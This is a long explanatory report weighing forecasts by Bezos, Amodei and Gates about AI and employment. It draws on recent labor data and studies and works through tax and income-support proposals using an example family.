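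### When AI does most of a job

Another objection is that AI automates individual tasks, while a job consists of many different ones. McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning it does some difficult things well and some easy things badly. He points out that every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes tasks Claude doesn't handle, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

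This is close to what Amodei himself argued in 2024 and again in May 2026, when he cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen with work if customers buy much more of it when it gets cheaper.

How many jobs survive depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI takes over 90% of an accountant's work, so that one accountant can serve ten times as many clients, and the price of accounting falls by 90%. If customers buy ten times as much accounting, the number of accountants stays the same. If they buy three times as much, seven in ten accountants lose their jobs. Most people need their taxes done only once a year, however low the price, while companies might want far more financial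 analysis than they can afford now.

Lichtenberg points out that this kind of adjustment takes time, and Amodei repeatedly warns that there will be little of it. The remaining work may also suit some people much better than others. Checking an AI's work takes experience, and McCrory finds that people who know their field well get better results from AI and recover more easily when it makes a mistake. A law firm could therefore give its partners more work while hiring few new graduates. Total employment could stay high even if Amodei is right about entry-level jobs.

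A steady number of jobs also wouldn't show that workers are safe. As AI goes from doing half of a job to 90% of it, the remaining human work can become more valuable, because everything else depends on it. Once AI can do the last 10%, that advantage disappears. Amodei can therefore predict both more productive workers and lasting job losses without contradicting himself, though he rarely says which stage he means.

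Companies also have some choice in the meantime. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) notes that Amodei's January essay distinguishes between using AI for "cost savings", which means doing the same work with fewer people, and for "innovation", which means doing more work with the same people. Amodei wants Anthropic to steer its customers towards innovation. But a company whose sales aren't growing has little use for more output, and a seller of AI has limited power to change that.

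### Whether new work will appear in time

Historical precedent supports Bezos here. People in 1900 couldn't have named most of the jobs their great-grandchildren would do, so the fact that nobody can list the jobs of 2040 is weak evidence that there won't be any. Amodei and Gates need to explain why new jobs wouldn't appear this time as they did before.

They argue that earlier machines could do only what they were built to do. Farm workers displaced by harvesters could move to office jobs that the machines couldn't do, but an AI system that has taken over one kind of office work may be able to learn the next kind faster than a person can. Anthropic's policy framework acknowledges that if this is true across most of the economy, retraining and help with finding jobs may not be enough to restore full employment.

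This is a good reason to expect fewer new jobs than in the past, but it doesn't show that there will be almost none. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that automation brings no new tasks for people. They also change several other assumptions, so we can't tell from the results how much of the damage comes from that one. Some new work will stay human even when AI could do it, if customers insist on dealing with a person or the law makes a person responsible for a decision.

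New jobs could also make up for the losses nationally but come too late for the people who were laid off. A 50-year-old accountant who loses a job in 2028 gains little from an industry that starts hiring in 2035, and may have to move or start over in a junior position. The transition could be very hard on people like that even if Gates and Amodei are wrong that work will run out.

### The interests of AI companies

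Skeptics suspect that AI executives predict mass unemployment because it makes their products sound powerful. Investors who believe AI will replace half of all junior office workers will pay more for shares in the company that sells it. According to CTV News' *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026), Gates's essay was also likely to meet resistance from many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's poor reputation.

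Amodei's incentives conflict, though. 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, linked the industry's softer tone in the spring to the companies' preparations for going public, when talk of mass unemployment could invite regulation. Critics could therefore attribute an executive's dramatic forecasts to a wish to sell AI, and reassuring ones to a wish to sell shares.

Amodei's proposals are more informative. He has suggested that governments might have to tax AI companies to support people whose work is no longer needed, which would cost Anthropic money. A skeptic could answer that such a proposal costs Anthropic nothing until it becomes law. Anthropic has also published findings that are inconvenient for its chief executive, including McCrory's. Gates has less to gain, since he plans to give away virtually all of his wealth within 20 years, but Microsoft, which he co-founded, also sells AI.

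This is a reason to give more weight to arguments that outsiders can check, such as those about how quickly companies adopt AI, than to an executive's confidence about what unreleased models will do. It doesn't show whether the forecasts are right.

### Where the three men differ

All three expect AI to produce enormous wealth eventually, and they disagree mostly about the transition. Amodei wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate "just how radical the upside of AI could be", and Gates's two-day workweek would require even more abundance than Bezos's three-day one.

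| | Bezos | Amodei | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | "Piece by piece", with very significant progress in about ten years | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | Faster than governments and society are preparing for |
| Why people stop working | They can afford to | AI does their work | AI and robots do their work |
| Who gets the gains | Everybody, because they "can't help but be shared" | Many people could miss out unless governments act | AI could be a great equalizer or a terrible source of injustice |
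| Role of government | Avoid regulating too early and issue building permits faster | Slow the job losses and share the gains | Build new institutions before unemployment rises |

Bezos has the hardest position to defend, because he needs AI to make families much richer within a reasonable time without many of them losing their jobs first. None of Anthropic's scenarios produces both by 2030. In the substantial scenario, unemployment stays low, but average pay is only about 9% higher than in mid-2026. That would let one earner make up for a partner's lost pay only if the partner had brought in less than a tenth of the family's income. In the extreme scenario, average pay rises by about 18%, enough to replace a partner who brought in 15%, but nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed.

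## What jobs and wages data show so far

If Bezos is right, the data should show rising real pay, more vacancies than employers can fill, and people leaving work by choice. If Amodei is right, they should show rising unemployment, weak pay, and fewer openings for beginners. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) summarizes the latest official jobs report, the source of most of the figures in this table.

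| | Bezos's forecast | Amodei's forecast | Newest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Low | 10% to 20% by 2030 | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| Vacancies | More than employers can fill | Few | About one per unemployed person in mid-2026 |
| Real hourly pay | Rises a lot | Weak | Down about 0.7% in the year to November |
| Size of the labor force | Shrinks because people can afford to leave | Shrinks because people give up looking | Down 1 million in a year |
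| Couples with children | More live on one income by choice | More live on one income after a layoff | Both parents worked full-time in a record 52% in 2025 |
| Beginners | Plenty of openings | Few openings | Young tech workers' unemployment is above the rate for all tech workers |

Average hourly pay was $38.10 in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That was 3.0% more than a year earlier, but prices had risen 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. A broader measure, which includes benefits, rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Even at that rate, hourly pay would take about 41 years to rise 50% after inflation.

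Unemployment fell in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, called the report "awesomely strong" and thinks employers can't add many jobs because few people are free to take them. Retirement and lower immigration are likelier reasons for most of the decline in the labor force than the one Bezos predicts, that families will be rich enough to live on one paycheck. If people were quitting because their families had become richer, employers would be raising pay to replace them, but pay isn't keeping up with prices.

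Even if all of the million people missing from the shrinking labor force had lost their jobs to AI and given up looking, counting them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to only about 4.6%, far below Amodei's forecast.

One month of jobs data is also weak evidence. The same report cut the estimate of jobs added in September from 60,000 to 3,000. The biggest losses in November were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transportation and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000), where most people wouldn't look first for the effects of AI.

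### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from data on workers early in their careers. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The study follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026.

They sort occupations into five groups by the share of the work that language models could affect. Software development and customer service rank high, for instance, and construction ranks low. They then compare young workers in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

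| Workers at companies in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | About +4% |
| All workers | About +6% |

For every 100 young people working in occupations exposed to AI when ChatGPT came out, there are now 89. That is 19% below the 110 there would be if their employment had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

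Companies have reduced young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations mostly by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, young workers in these occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, whether by quitting or being laid off, and the drop was at least as large as in other occupations. Their base pay hasn't fallen behind, but the data leave out bonuses and stock, which are a large part of pay in technology and finance.

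The researchers also looked at how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in each occupation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. It didn't fall in the same way where users mostly use Claude to help with their own work, though this second pattern is less clear in newer usage data.

Amodei warned about this group, but the effect is much smaller than losing half of all entry-level office jobs. Many young people seem to have found other work, since total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a warehouse probably doesn't have the career or the pay that would one day support a family on one income.

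There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole 18-percentage-point gap in young people's employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to it. Exposed occupations employ many more college graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. The gap shrinks to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. They point out that this adjustment might remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

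Part of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. It was back to its 2018–19 level around the time ChatGPT appeared and has kept falling since, so the end of the boom can't explain the whole decline.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the same thing is happening at companies that aren't ADP customers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but they disagree in education, health care and public administration. So the trouble for beginners in typical office industries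 is probably real, but applying the ADP figures to the whole country would exaggerate it.

Other work from 2026 has mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker that finds a broadly similar pattern in government employment records. Researchers at the California Policy Lab found some signs of more layoffs among exposed college graduates who claimed unemployment benefits. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found, using online profiles and job advertisements, that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires. This is plausible because beginners are harder to train over video calls. However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires.

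### Companies that use AI and companies that don't

The ADP study compares occupations, so it can't show whether the companies hiring fewer beginners are the ones using AI. Two economists checked this in Denmark, where the government can link survey answers to everybody's pay records.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses surveys of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covers 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. The paper compares the pay and hours of people who use AI chatbots with those of similar people who don't, before and after ChatGPT came out. It makes the same comparison between workplaces that encourage chatbot use and workplaces that don't.

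The study found no effect on pay or hours in either comparison, even among people who used chatbots every day or said the tools saved them a lot of time. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The results count against Amodei's argument and also against Bezos's, since the workers who became more productive weren't paid more.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and kept young workers at the same rate as those that didn't. If AI had caused the decline, one would expect it to be worse at the companies using it. The Danish result is the best reason to suspect that something other than AI explains at least part of the American gap.

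However, the Danish pay records end in December 2024, before AI agents that can do long tasks on their own were common. The comparison between workplaces is also less clear because about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to encourage chatbot use had still used chatbots on the job. And AI can reduce hiring at companies that don't use it. A firm may leave a junior position empty because it expects AI to do the work next year, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI.

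The study contains some early signs of what Bezos hopes for. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and those who switched saw their pay grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay. But too few people switched to affect average pay, and people who are quick to try new tools may already be more ambitious.

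### Yale's and McCrory's search for an overall effect

To look for AI's effect on the whole American job market, the Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since November 2022. For example, if clerks went from 10% of all workers to 8% while nurses went from 2% to 4%, the mix would have changed by 2 percentage points. The lab's report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), compares the pace of change with earlier periods, including the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

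The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration had begun before AI was in wide use. Occupations more exposed to AI had not lost more jobs or seen a bigger rise in unemployment than others. In an article for Brookings, the researchers described the job market as mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Yale lab has kept updating its figures, and in 2026 it still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

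Anthropic's Peter McCrory reached much the same conclusion in July 2026, writing that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no greater rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs involve many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs involve few. If AI were already replacing office workers at the pace Amodei describes, unemployment should have risen more in the first group.

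McCrory noticed that companies had been hiring fewer young people for jobs highly exposed to AI over the past year. His main measure is poorly suited to detecting this because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed lawyer or programmer, and neither does one who gives up on law and takes a job in a café.

The change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed in nationwide figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11% drop in employment among those exposed young workers reduces total employment by about 0.6%, and other jobs made up for most of that. McCrory and the Yale researchers can therefore be right that there has been no general damage to the job market, even if young people in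 exposed occupations have a much harder time starting their careers.

### Goldman's estimate of jobs lost each month

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has estimated how many jobs AI eliminates. Gioino cited an estimate of roughly 16,000 a month in her June article on Bezos. Fortune reported a lower figure on 1 June, a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Lichtenberg (2026) still used that lower figure in December, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

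Goldman estimated the number of these jobs with a model instead of counting them. Its supporting evidence is that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. That could also happen if the industries that adopted AI fastest, such as software, had hired too many people during the pandemic. Goldman finds the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

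Even if Goldman's estimate is right, it is small compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or fire in an ordinary month. In the rough calculation for Amodei's forecast, AI would eliminate 10 million entry-level jobs in five years, which is about 167,000 a month, or 15 times Goldman's estimate.

AI is also creating jobs, mostly in construction. Goldman calculates that employment in construction work linked to data centers is 319,000 higher than it would be if it had followed the industry's normal trend since 2022. In June the figure was 212,000. At 11,000 a month, AI would take 29 months to eliminate 319,000 jobs. These construction jobs are the closest thing in the data to the rising demand for workers that Bezos describes, but they come from companies spending on AI rather than from AI making people more productive. The work also ends when the buildings are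 finished, and a laid-off graphic designer would have to retrain before wiring a data center.

Goldman's more recent research is a bit more worrying. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman thought AI was affecting only a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October it saw effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that people aged 35 and over are hit hardest. This doesn't contradict the ADP study, because few experienced workers may be losing jobs to AI even if those who do can have a harder time than workers in their early twenties who lose theirs.

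### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

American employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, according to a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Two-thirds of those cuts came in the first 11 months of 2026.

| | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
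| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The count of job cuts attributed to AI was 38,579 in one month and 1,265 in another. It varies this much because a few big announcements dominate it, whereas a technology that spreads gradually would not replace workers so unevenly. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of that increase, and many of those jobs won't disappear for years.

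More kinds of companies are now blaming AI for job cuts, though. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that in November they included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced more cuts that month than in any other on record.

These counts can overstate AI's effect because employers choose the reason they give, and crediting AI can impress investors. Some companies are also cutting staff to pay for AI. Lichtenberg reports that Challenger said in April that the money for those jobs goes to AI whether or not AI takes over the work. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast think employers who cite AI should name the work it will change. A company that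 can't name the work probably hasn't automated it.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Much of that drop came from the government, which made huge cuts in 2025, but announced cuts elsewhere also fell by more than a fifth. If AI were adding many layoffs to the usual number, one would expect the total to rise.

The counts can understate the effect too, and this may be the bigger problem. Suppose a bank that usually hires 100 graduates a year decides that AI can do some of the work and hires only 60. Forty fewer graduates get jobs there, but the bank has laid nobody off and has nothing to announce. If companies are responding to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as the ADP study suggests, then a count of layoffs misses most of the effect. It also misses companies that cut jobs without giving a reason and those that don't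 replace people who leave.

### Interest rates, overhiring and immigration

Several other changes affected the job market at about the same time as AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes companies more reluctant to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high rates and inflation. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists expected rates to go up again.

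But interest rates don't seem to explain the gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations. Construction depends heavily on interest rates and has little exposure to AI, so high rates should hurt workers in the less exposed group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and might miss how much technology startups had come to rely on low interest rates.

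Overhiring is a better explanation for the technology industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. But the gap was about the same when the researchers left out computer jobs, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology companies. Receptionists and bookkeepers are also highly exposed to AI, and neither the tax change nor a boom in software hiring explains why there are fewer openings for young people in those jobs.

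A general slowdown in hiring hurts young people more than others, because people with jobs can keep them while graduates need vacancies. Economists call the current situation a "low-hire, low-fire" market. It could explain why young workers are doing worse than older ones, even if AI has had no effect. It could also explain part of the gap between young workers in jobs that are more exposed to AI and those in jobs that are less exposed, because the more exposed jobs hire more of their new staff straight from college. But the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

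When fewer immigrants arrive, the labor force grows more slowly or shrinks, so unemployment can hold steady even when employers add very few jobs. Low unemployment is therefore less reassuring than it would have been a few years ago. Lower immigration probably doesn't explain the gap among young workers. Immigrants are especially common in construction, farming and cleaning, so having fewer of them would hold back employment in the jobs least exposed to AI and make the gap look smaller.

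### Why the calm may not last

So far the data don't support either forecast, though Amodei's has slightly more evidence behind it. Beginners in office jobs exposed to AI are struggling in roughly the way he predicted, though AI may be only part of the reason. Unemployment is far below the 10% he warned of, but his forecast runs to 2030. Low unemployment and a boom in data center construction are consistent with Bezos's forecast. But unemployment would also be low if AI had barely affected jobs yet, and there is no sign of the large rise in real pay that he says will let people quit.

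Today's low layoff figures are a poor guide to what will happen in a recession. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, expects AI to displace one in 11 workers, or more than 14 million people. He finds that companies have tended to save their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A manager whose team of ten could do its work with eight has little reason to fire anyone while business is good, but has to make cuts when sales fall, and then finds that the team doesn't need replacements. Goldman expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year and thinks the layoffs are only delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

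AI is also spreading and improving faster than researchers can measure its effects. A quarter of American workplaces now use it, 2.3 percentage points more than companies had predicted six months earlier. Even the ADP study stops in June 2026, so it can't show the effects of the models released in the fall. Anthropic's mild and extreme scenarios also look almost the same until late 2027.

If the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman estimated for June 2026 doubled every year, AI would be eliminating 176,000 a month by June 2030, about the pace that Amodei's forecast requires. But the losses over those four years would total only about 2.9 million jobs, so unemployment would still be far below 10% at his deadline. For his forecast to come true, losses would have to grow much faster or come all at once in a recession.

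Bezos's forecast could also come true late, because companies often need years to turn a new technology into higher productivity, and pay may take even longer to rise. That would help couples in the 2030s but do little for someone who finished college in 2026 and can't find a first job.

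## Taxes and income support that would share the gains

When Bezos argued for tax cuts in May, his example was an imaginary nurse in Queens who earns $75,000 a year. Suppose she has two children, aged 8 and 11, and a husband who earns $45,000 answering customers' questions for an insurance company. If the company gives his work to an AI system, the family's earnings drop from $120,000 to $75,000. Its take-home pay falls by less, about $36,000, because it also owes less federal tax. Under the 2026 rules, take-home pay goes from $105,000 to $69,000, leaving out state and city taxes.

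The table shows what the proposals of Bezos, Amodei and Gates, and a few related ones, would be worth to this family in the first year, before any tax on the benefits.

| Proposal | Worth to the family | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bezos's tax cut, for the lower-earning half only | $0 | The family earns too much to qualify |
| Bezos's tax cut, extended to families like the nurse's | $240 | None |
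| Unemployment insurance as it works now | $11,250 | He looks for work; payments usually stop after 26 weeks |
| Wage insurance as Amodei describes it | $15,000 | He takes a new job that pays $30,000 |
| An AI tax that replaces the taxes lost with his job | $12,300 | The government gives all of it to the family |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for each adult | $24,000 | None |
| Capital account with a $1,000 deposit | $50 | The account earns 5% a year |
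| Four-day week with work-sharing benefits | $40,500 | His employer cuts everybody's hours instead of his job |

### Bezos's tax cut

Bezos told Sorkin that the nurse pays more than $12,000 a year in taxes. He also said that the lower-earning half of Americans pay only 3% of all taxes, and that "it should be zero", according to CNBC. If she were single, she would owe roughly this much in 2026:

| Tax on a single New Yorker who earns $75,000 | Amount |
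|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $7,670 |
| Payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare | $5,738 |
| State and city income tax | About $5,900 |
| Total | About $19,300 |

So $12,000 is, if anything, too low, but Bezos can only have reached it by counting more than federal income tax. The 3% counts only that tax, so it understates the revenue lost by ending all the taxes included in the $12,000. Econofact's *Do the bottom half of workers in the U.S. contribute 3%* (2026) cites an estimate that the lowest-earning 60% pay 16.4% of all taxes. Krugman makes the same objection in *Bezos, Backlash and Zombies* and adds that about 80% of Americans pay more in payroll taxes than in income tax.

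If Bezos means federal income tax alone, he is right that the government could afford to exempt the lower half of earners. Americans paid about $2.1 trillion of it in 2023, so the lower half's 3% share is roughly $65 billion a year, or about 1% of federal spending. But the lower half files about 77 million tax returns, so the exemption would save only about $850 per return a year on average. The poorest 40% of households already pay no federal income tax on average once tax credits are included, according to InvestmentNews' *Bezos calls for zero income tax on bottom half of earners*.

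The nurse wouldn't save anything, because she isn't in the lower half. The dividing line in 2023 was about $54,000, according to Fortune (2026), and registered nurses around New York actually average about $96,000, according to Reason (2026). A strict cutoff would also leave some workers worse off after a raise, since a single worker who went from $54,000 to $54,001 would owe about $4,300. Congress could avoid this by making the first $54,000 tax-free for everybody, but then the upper half would get a tax cut too. If the tax on each of that half's 77 million returns fell by $4,000, that would add about $300 billion a year to the cost.

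Even if Bezos's tax cut included the nurse, it would save her family only $240 after her husband's layoff. On one income the couple owe $4,640 in federal income tax, and the child tax credit already takes $4,400 off that. Ending her payroll tax as well would save them another $5,738, but the government would then need another source of money for Social Security and Medicare. Bezos suggested his tax cut "instead of universal basic income", but people who have lost the most pay would get the least from it, and her husband, who has no earnings to tax, would get nothing himself.

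### Wage insurance and help with finding work

The policy framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay ties aid to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers who keep their staff, and easier entry to licensed occupations. At 10%, it adds longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. It proposes basic income and new taxes only if unemployment rises above any past peak.

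Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the family would get the mildest version. This makes some sense, because the husband has a better chance of finding work than in a slump. But if he is still looking after a year, a low national rate won't help him pay his bills. The rate can also stay low because people give up looking. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch pay and labor force participation too, and Amodei's first proposal is better official data on the jobs AI displaces.

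Wage insurance is for people who lose one job and take another that pays less. Say the husband finds work at a hotel front desk for $30,000. In the version Amodei describes in a footnote, the government pays him the whole $15,000 difference from his old pay. Without it, he might turn down the hotel job and wait for an office job he never gets.

Paying the whole difference, though, would leave him with $45,000 whether he took a $20,000 job or a $30,000 one, so he'd have little reason to look for the better-paid job. The United States has tried a less generous version for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. Under those rules, if the husband were old enough, he'd get $37,500 a year with the $30,000 job and $30,000 to $32,500 with the $20,000 job, until he reached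 the limit.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied this program by comparing workers just old enough to qualify, at 50, with workers slightly too young. Workers can't choose their age, so this comparison is nearly as good as a randomized trial. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The researchers also concluded that the program paid for itself.

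The husband's case shows how that could happen. If the offer gets him into the $30,000 job four months earlier, the government saves $7,500 in unemployment benefits and collects about $2,700 in federal taxes on the $10,000 he earns in that time. Together, these slightly exceed the $10,000 it pays him. But if he would have taken the job just as soon anyway, the government recovers none of the $10,000. Amodei's version would cost $30,000 over two years. Because unemployment benefits usually stop after 26 weeks, the government would recover less than $20,000 of that even if the husband went back to work a year sooner.

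Anthropic calls the evidence from Canada and Germany "less encouraging". Canada ran a randomized trial that offered to make up 75% of lost pay. Wage insurance also works only if the worker can find another job. If AI replaces the hotel's front-desk staff two years later, the husband will have to start again from $30,000.

A tax credit for employers could save his original job, but many companies would claim it for workers they would have kept anyway. If a $5,000 credit saves one job for every ten workers it covers, each saved job costs $50,000, which is more than he earned. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud. It is also lukewarm about ordinary government retraining, but notes that short programs tied to specific employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly.

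### Basic income and capital accounts

The husband could receive a basic income without finding a job, and nobody would have to decide whether AI caused him to lose his last one. If each adult got $1,000 a month, the amount OpenResearch tested, the payments would replace about two-thirds of the couple's lost take-home pay. People in that trial worked a little less, but not nearly enough to cancel out the payments.

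Paying $12,000 a year to roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spends now. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. But the capital gains tax brings in at most a few hundred billion dollars a year, so even doubling that wouldn't come close to covering the cost.

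Amodei assumes that AI will have made the country much richer by then. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, income from capital in 2030 is 81% higher than it would be without AI. If the owners of capital would otherwise get 40% of a $30 trillion economy, that increase is nearly $10 trillion a year, and a third of it would pay for the basic income. In the modest scenario there is far less to tax, but far fewer people need the money. The worst case, which the scenarios leave out, is that AI replaces many workers without producing much growth.

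Supporting only people who have lost work would cost much less. Replacing half the pay of 10 million people who used to earn $45,000 a year would cost $225 billion a year, about 7% of the cost of the basic income. The government would also have to work out who qualifies, and employers' explanations for their layoffs are a poor guide.

An essay in Democracy Journal rejects basic income for giving up on the idea that people should contribute through work. It calls for policies that create new jobs and steer companies toward using AI to improve existing jobs. The husband may well agree if he liked his job, but he needs something to live on until those new jobs exist. The essay's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent basic income than against temporary support.

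*Capital accounts* would give people a share of companies' profits instead of a regular payment. In July 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, and the government will deposit $1,000 for those born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make these permanent and extend them, first to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in exposed occupations, who could withdraw money to retrain or move. The nurse's children are too old for the deposit, but her husband would be among the first adults to get an account.

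The account wouldn't help him much. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $1,630 in ten years. He would need $1.1 million to draw $45,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. Anthropic admits that these accounts are too slow to help people who lose their jobs soon, and argues that the government should therefore start early.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, points out that the existing accounts can hold only index funds, and it would like to let them own stakes in AI companies. Index funds already own shares in large listed companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, so as of June the change would have mattered most for private companies such as Anthropic. Donald Trump likes the general idea. In remarks Fortune reported in June, he talked about "giving back something to the public" and said people would become very rich. Giving every adult $1,000 of stock would cost $270 billion but earn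 each of them only about $50 a year.

### Gates's tax on AI and robots

In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of his August essay, Gates proposes taxing robots and AI tokens, the small chunks of text AI companies use to bill customers. He argues that the tax system now encourages companies to choose machines over workers, because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off the cost of a robot right away.

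Companies can deduct wages too, so the write-off alone doesn't favor machines over workers, but the payroll tax does. The insurance company paid $3,443 in payroll tax on top of the husband's $45,000 salary, and pays none on the AI system.

When he stops working, the government also loses $6,885 in payroll tax from him and his employer, and $5,400 of the couple's income tax. Gates also worries that governments would have less revenue just as more people needed help. Gates's essay came out shortly after federal borrowing reached $40 trillion, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026).

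Gates has argued for taxing robots since 2017, when he gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on it. If a robot takes over, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level", he said, as quoted in ITPro's *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates*. He wanted the money to pay for jobs looking after old people and helping children in schools. In February 2017, European lawmakers rejected a proposal to tax robot owners to fund retraining, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

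The standard objection to a robot tax is that it discourages investment that makes everybody richer. Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary, called the idea "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University said that robots help some workers do their jobs, so taxing robots could mean less hiring and smaller raises. According to Pringle, Gates answers that critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that a world with so much innovation can tolerate "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed.

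The tax would protect a job only if it were more than the company would save by replacing the worker. If the AI system costs the insurance company $5,000 a year, replacing the husband saves about $43,400. A tax of $12,285, enough to make up for everything the government lost, would be nearly two and a half times the price of the software. But the company would still save about $31,000, so he would lose his job.

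If the software instead costs $46,000, the company saves only $2,400 by replacing him, and even a 7.65% tax, the employer's payroll tax rate, would wipe that out. The tax therefore mostly blocks what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technologies, which displace workers without saving much. Society loses very little when those are blocked, which answers Summers better than Gates does. When AI is very cheap, the tax raises money but hardly protects jobs.

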